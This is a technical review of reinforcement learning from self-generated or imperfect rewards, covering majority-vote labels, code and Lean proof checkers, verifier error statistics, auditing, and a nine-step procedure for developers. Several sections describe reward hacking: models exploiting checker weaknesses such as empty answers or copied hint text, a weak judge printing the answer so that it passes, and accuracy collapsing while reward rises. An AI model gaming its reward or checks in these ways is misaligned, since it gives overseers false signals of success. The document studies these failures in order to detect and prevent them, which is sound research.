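### Training on a majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its training labels from the model's vote alone. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training uses 32 of these responses, and each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The next time the question comes up, the updated model votes again.

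Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 4.6% to 10.0%. Some of the gain may come from the models learning to finish within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH problems, a smaller Qwen model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Many rewards were right even when the label was wrong because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Suppose the right answer is 12 and all 16 responses are wrong. Two give 10, and the others each give a different number. The label is then 10, the most common answer. The 14 responses that don't match it get a reward of 0, as they should, so 87.5% of the rewards are right. If 37% of questions have a right label and the rest are like this one, 92% of all rewards are right.

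The 92% is only about five points higher than the roughly 87% a checker would have scored by rejecting everything, since the model got about 13% of its answers right. In the example, the only two rewarded responses are wrong, and GRPO gives each an advantage of +2.65. The damage may be limited because the answers are so scattered that a different wrong answer can win the next vote.

### When the majority is confidently wrong

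Voting does more harm when the wrong answers agree. If seven of eight responses give the same wrong answer and one is right, each wrong response gets an advantage of +0.38 and the right one gets −2.65. Voting also discards the margin, so a label that wins by 33 to 31 counts as much as one that wins by 64 to 0. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises voting for this.

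He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and β the weight of the penalty for drifting from its current behaviour. If training on one vote continued until it had no further effect, p would become

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, three such rounds would raise p from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves p only part of the way before the next vote, but if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is right.

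He et al. also trained a model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confident responses. On three problems, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Majority voting eventually fails on large training sets. When He and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, the model at first did as well as it did when trained with true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward from the vote kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct rewards in one run dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. Training collapsed by about step 1,000 even with the most stable settings. Small question sets, like those in the TTRL experiments, were safer.

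Gupta and Joshi also cite a run from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. As a remedy, *Don't Peek at the Answer* proposes leaving the final answer's tokens out of the update, so that the model can't earn reward just by learning which answer to write.

An average score can hide some of the damage. Suppose a model gets one question right 40% of the time and another 60%, and its majority answer to the first is wrong. Training that rewards the majority answer could move these rates to 0% and 100%, leaving the average at 50%. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that its three models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while their average accuracy held steady or rose.

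He et al. favour external checks because a compiler or proof checker doesn't get worse as the model changes. That is true of the software, but a language model usually has to write the program or formal statement that the software checks.

### Weighting the vote with code

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, added a code-executing judge to the vote. For each response, the judge reads the question and the reasoning and writes a short Python program. It is told to recompute the answer from the question and to use the reasoning only as a hint about the method. If the program's output matches the response's answer, the judge accepts the response, which then counts as several votes, usually five. A rejected response still counts as one vote. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and every response that gives that answer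 earns a reward of 1, even if the judge rejected it.

Liao and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC problems and MATH-500. The weighted vote beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and each model's average gain was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The largest single gain was on AIME, from 15.8% to 20.8%, which is equivalent to one and a half problems out of 30. Some of the plain-voting scores came from the TTRL paper, which used a slightly different token limit, so the comparison isn't exact.

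Running code accounted for about half of that largest gain. A judge that only read the responses raised the score to 18.3%, and letting it run programs added the remaining 2.5 points.

These gains came from a judge that accepted 41 to 59% of the right answers, with a precision of only 25 to 39%. The published figures roughly fit a judge that accepts 50% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, when 20% of all answers are right. Out of 100 answers, it would accept 10 right ones and 16 wrong ones, for a precision of 38%. Its verdicts would still be useful, because a right answer would be two and a half times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If accepted answers counted for five votes and rejected answers for one, a right answer would get 3 votes on average and a wrong one 1.8.

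A hard filter counts only the accepted responses. If the judge's errors were random and the model could write unlimited responses, this would favour right answers even more. In practice the filter leaves few votes, so a few errors can decide the result. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model writes 20 responses:

| Answer | Responses | Accepted by the judge | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Hard filter |
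|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

Plain voting picks 10 and the hard filter picks 7. Only the weighted vote picks 12, because it combines the judge's verdicts with the votes 12 already had. Two of the six responses the judge accepted are right, so its precision here is 33%. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, weights of two and five gave similar results, and only the hard filter made results worse.

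The weighted vote left most wrong labels unchanged. The majority answer was wrong on 73% of AIME questions, but the judge's verdicts changed only 5.4% of the labels.

A judge that is too weak can lower scores below those from plain voting, as happened with a judge of half a billion parameters. That judge often copied the response's answer into a program that only printed it, so the response passed automatically.

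The largest benefit came on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. Plain voting lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with checks by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. Plain voting may have failed because these puzzles have only four possible answers, so wrong responses can't spread across many different answers as they do on AIME.

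### Asking for a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks only the majority answer, but requires a formal proof. The policy writes eight responses to a question. A second model makes up to eight attempts to turn the question and the majority answer into a Lean statement, and a third checks that the statement matches the question. A fourth then tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, the responses with the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

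One question asks for the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y < 72. The proposed answer is 1152. A text-only judge went wrong by assuming that x and y were equal, but the prover found a proof using the point x = 8, y = 6. The formal statement is that 1152 is the least upper bound of the expression. This is slightly weaker than the claim that 1152 is the maximum, because an expression need not reach its least upper bound.

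The pipeline had 84.5% precision and 88.0% recall, while a text-only judge with 72 billion parameters had 75.9% and 96.1%. The pipeline's wrong acceptances come mainly from formal statements that don't match the question.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Text-only judge | Proof | True answers |
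|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 33.98 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 30.88 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 41.61 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

Average scores are almost the same after training with proofs and with true answers, but Qwen2.5-7B did better on AIME when trained with true answers. It scored 18.3% on the 2024 problems and 11.3% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.8% and 7.5% with proofs. Training with proofs made up the difference through higher scores on other tests, especially one of general knowledge.

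Chance could explain much of the lead over majority voting. One comparison run rewarded the majority answer whether or not it had a proof. By the paper's formula, this is the same reward as in plain majority voting, so the two runs should score equally well. But the comparison run scored 28.3 to plain voting's 32.6 with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and 34.2 to 41.4 with Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues blame the lower scores on rewarding unproved answers, but plain voting does that too. Unless something else differed between the runs, repeating the same training can change the average by about seven points, which is more than the proof method's lead of 0.9 to 2.8 points over plain voting.

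### When no proof is found

When the prover fails, Chen and colleagues set the majority answer aside and reward each remaining response according to how many of the others agree with it, because giving every response a reward of 0 would teach the model nothing.

Suppose four of eight responses give the majority answer, three give another answer and one gives a third. With the settings in the experiments, the advantages are about −0.02 for each majority response, +0.84 for each of the three and −2.42 for the last. The method therefore mainly rewards the second most common answer, which nobody has checked. If the majority answer was right but the prover failed to prove it, training pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

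Giving every response 0 in these cases lowered the average score by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Scores varied so much even when the rewards were identical that this drop is weak evidence for the more complicated method.

### Coverage, cost and errors

The weighted vote produces a label for every question, because rejected responses keep one vote. The proof method confirmed 53% of majority answers at the start of training with Qwen2.5-7B and 71% by step 400. Coverage may be lower on harder questions, since the model that writes Lean statements produced a valid one for 95% of MATH-500 problems but only 67% of AIME 2025 problems. Checking only the majority answer misses few correct answers, because the majority answer was wrong and a minority answer right on only 5 to 9% of questions.

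Checking with code takes much less compute than the proof method. With 64 responses per question, it increased tokens by 61% and training time by about 25%. Running each program took about 0.05 seconds. The proof method uses three models with 32 billion parameters each, and it added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100. Storing verdicts for reuse reduces the added time later in training.

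The two checkers are more similar than the large gap in precision makes them look. At the start of training with proofs, 51% of the majority answers were right. Given the proof pipeline's precision and recall, this implies that it accepted about 17% of the wrong ones, close to the estimated 20% for the judge that runs Python. The pipeline accepts far more of the right answers, but a larger share of the answers it checks are also right to begin with. If only 20% of them were right, its precision would be about 57%.

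The Python judge's errors may also affect training differently from the proof pipeline's. The judge writes a new program for each response, so some of its mistakes will vary from one vote to the next. The proof pipeline reuses its stored verdicts, so a wrong acceptance lasts for the rest of training and acts like the wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's experiments, which matched the model's own mistakes.

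All these models are small, with at most 4 billion parameters in the Python experiments and 14 billion in the proof experiments. Most are Qwen models that may have seen the benchmarks in training, so a majority vote could just recover memorised answers. The Llama models also improved, but with proofs their gain over plain voting was only 0.9 points.

Developers may need an answer key for only some of the problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose the 20% at random.

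## How can a checker's errors be measured and reduced?

A developer can estimate a checker's error rates by having people review a sample of its verdicts. The estimate applies to the model that wrote the sampled answers. Training changes that model, so a review done only before training can badly understate the checker's error rates at the end of training.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

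In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers, including answers to 2,347 mathematics problems. The judges saw each solution but no reference answer. A Qwen2.5-72B judge rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate was 32% on Llama's answers and 83% on Qwen3's. J can't be higher than the share of wrong answers rejected, so it was at most 0.68 on Llama's answers and 0.17 on Qwen3's.

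Harder questions probably don't explain the drop. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges caught. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models' solutions more often contain visible errors, such as contradictions. A strong model's solution may miss a case but otherwise be consistent, so it looks sound.

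A better judge doesn't necessarily help. On answers from strong models, GPT-4o improved results little more than Qwen2.5-7B did.

This evidence comes from comparing different models rather than following one model through training, and the judges had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that checkers with a key drift in the same way. The hypothesis has some support, since Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejects more correct answers from stronger models.

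### Errors that cluster within a group

If a checker's errors were independent, many would cancel out in the group average that GRPO uses. But responses to one question often give the answer in the same form, so a checker that can't parse one of them may fail on all of them.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between errors in a group was 0.530, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.500 to 0.560. By the formula used earlier for votes among judges, eight responses are then worth

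8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70

independent ones. Larger groups hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of responses would be worth only 1.89. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

The figure of 0.530 may overstate the problem. Xin calculated it from rule-based verdicts, without human labels to separate wrong verdicts from wrong answers. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect shared difficulty, as Xin acknowledges, because a model often gets every attempt at a hard question wrong.

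Xin did not train any models, so the effect on learning is uncertain. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, errors that affected a whole group did less harm than scattered ones. But those errors were random, while an error caused by the form of the answer will probably recur each time the question comes up.

### How many verdicts to check

Suppose an auditor checks n verdicts and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

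(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a checker makes no errors in 100 verdicts, we can conclude only that its error rate is probably below 3%. With no errors in 1,000 verdicts, that bound falls to 0.3%. A single error in n verdicts raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The formula assumes independent verdicts. If the 1,000 verdicts came from 125 groups of eight, with a correlation of 0.53 within each group, they would give about as much information as 212 independent ones, and the bound would be roughly 1.4%. An auditor can avoid this correlation by taking one response per question.

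The auditor should also sample accepted and rejected answers separately. Suppose a checker accepts 9,000 of 10,000 answers. A random sample of 600 would contain only about 60 rejected answers, too few for a good estimate of how many were right. If the auditor instead checks 300 of each kind, the results might look like this:

| Verdict | Answers | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in total |
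|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 180 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 200 |

The checker accepted 180 of about 980 wrong answers, so its false positive rate is about 18%, even though only 2% of the answers it accepted are wrong. It rejected 200 of 9,020 correct answers, so its false negative rate is about 2%. Showing that the false positive rate is below 1% would require 300 answers known to be wrong, all of which the checker rejected. Finding no errors in 300 accepted answers would not show this, because the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

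Metamorphic tests can add many more cases, but they can't show which errors the model will actually trigger.

### What the training reward can't reveal

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin study a checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p now be the share of responses the checker accepts, and q the share of those accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are right is p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 50%, the reward goes up but the share of right responses falls from 48% to 40%. In general, accuracy falls while reward rises when

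p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The training logs show p but not q. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the logs is guaranteed to detect wrong responses that the checker accepts. Consider the case of two hypothetical training runs with the same checker, questions and starting model, where the checker accepts only correct responses in the first run but some wrong ones in the second. Training depends only on the verdicts, so both runs produce the same logs, and any alarm based on those logs will go off equally often in both.

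Alarms can still be useful in practice. Someone who sees that many responses are empty can tell that something is wrong, but only by using knowledge of the task that the verdicts don't provide.

In an audit, a person or a trusted program labels some of the accepted responses. The developer uses the wrong ones to estimate h, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase accepted errors fastest. The developer then removes the part of h that lies along g, the direction that increases the reward fastest, and moves the parameters against what remains. This correction therefore doesn't change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment, so any reduction in accepted errors produces an equal gain in right answers.

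Accepted errors fall only if the correction is stronger than the reward's push towards them:

λ × |h⊥|² > h · g

Here λ is the strength of the correction and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. The proof also assumes exact gradients, no false negatives and audits that cover all the accepted errors. Partial audits can work if correcting the audited errors also reduces the others.

Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. It had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last pair. Each prompt included a hint in which only that pair was correct, so copying the hint earned the reward. Each run had 20 rounds and 320 responses in total. The table gives averages over five runs, measured on 32 test prompts with four responses each.

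| Training | Accepted | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The effect is large, but the experiment favoured audits. Wrong answers that the checker accepted already made up 39% of the starting model's responses, so even a few audits would find many. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 labels per run. If only 1 in 1,000 accepted responses had been wrong, the chance of finding at least one with 72 labels would have been about 7%. Full auditing took about 293 labels for 320 responses, and a developer with that many labels could simply use them as the reward.

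Removing the part of h along g made less difference than the audits. Without that step, accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended about as high, at 98.4% with full auditing.

### Why accuracy on a test set is a weak guide

In tests by Chen and colleagues, xVerify was about eight points more accurate than Math-Verify at judging mathematics answers. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved results by only 0.8 points when it replaced Math-Verify as the training reward. One likely reason is that models trained with Math-Verify learn to put their answers in a box, which avoids many of the checker's errors.

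The gain can be much larger, as it was when CompassVerifier replaced Math-Verify. Test accuracy distinguishes very poor checkers from good ones. In one study in the survey, checkers with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. But developers often choose between checkers that are all fairly accurate, and then test accuracy is a poor guide to which will train a better model.

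Choosing a checker according to the form of the answer can help. Xin compared several checkers with human labels on 5,556 responses. For answers with units, exact string comparison was right 60.3% of the time and numerical comparison 100%. For answers ending in a full stop, numerical comparison was right 75.0% of the time and CompassVerifier-3B 86.7%. Using the best checker for each form gave 97.1% accuracy on the 55.6% of responses this method covered. Xin chose the checkers using the same labels that measured their accuracy, so accuracy on new answers would probably be lower.

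Developers can also train a judge to reject answers known to fool it. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, this prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

### Before, during and after training

Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report a checker's settings and coverage, both error rates at the start and end of training, and an oracle reward alongside the training reward. They also recommend control runs, several model families and audited reference answers. A developer about to train on a checker could turn these recommendations into the following procedure. Its order and sample sizes are matters of judgement.

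1. Record the checker's version, extraction settings and time limit, then test it on the reference answers and on rewritten versions of them. The evidence for this step is strong, since Xin found that two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on about half of the rewrites.

2. Check a sample of the reference answers, especially for questions the model always gets wrong. Audits of several datasets have found many wrong answers, and correcting them was the only remedy that worked in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

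3. Have the starting model answer the training questions, then label 300 accepted and 300 rejected responses, one per question. Statistics justify the separate samples. The number 300 is a compromise between precision and cost, because 600 labels take 20 hours at two minutes each.

4. Try to fool the checker with empty answers, single symbols, text copied from the question and incomplete lists of solutions. Experiments show that models can learn to exploit such weaknesses, but passing these tests doesn't prove that a checker is safe.

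5. Fix the errors that the tests reveal. Better clean-up rules or a second checker can recover right answers that the first one rejected, and there is good evidence that this improves training. A second checker can also introduce false positives, so repeat the third and fourth steps with the combined system. Correcting the updates for known error rates makes sense only if the errors are close to random.

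6. Make short control runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. The evidence for this is strong for Qwen models, which can improve on some benchmarks even with random rewards.

7. During training, compare the reward with a more trusted check on a sample of new responses. Both the proof by Moya and colleagues and the collapses that Huang and colleagues observed support using an independent check. How often to do it is a judgement, though a sudden jump in reward is a good reason to do it immediately.

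8. If accepted errors are increasing, stop training, return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the checker. This is common sense more than a tested method. Using audit labels to correct the updates is a possible alternative, but the evidence for it in language models comes from one very small model on one artificial task.

9. After training, repeat the audit on the final model's responses and test the model with a different grader on questions published after its training data ended. The evidence that error rates change is strongest for judges without an answer key. For other checkers, the main argument for a second audit is that it costs little compared with training on bad rewards.
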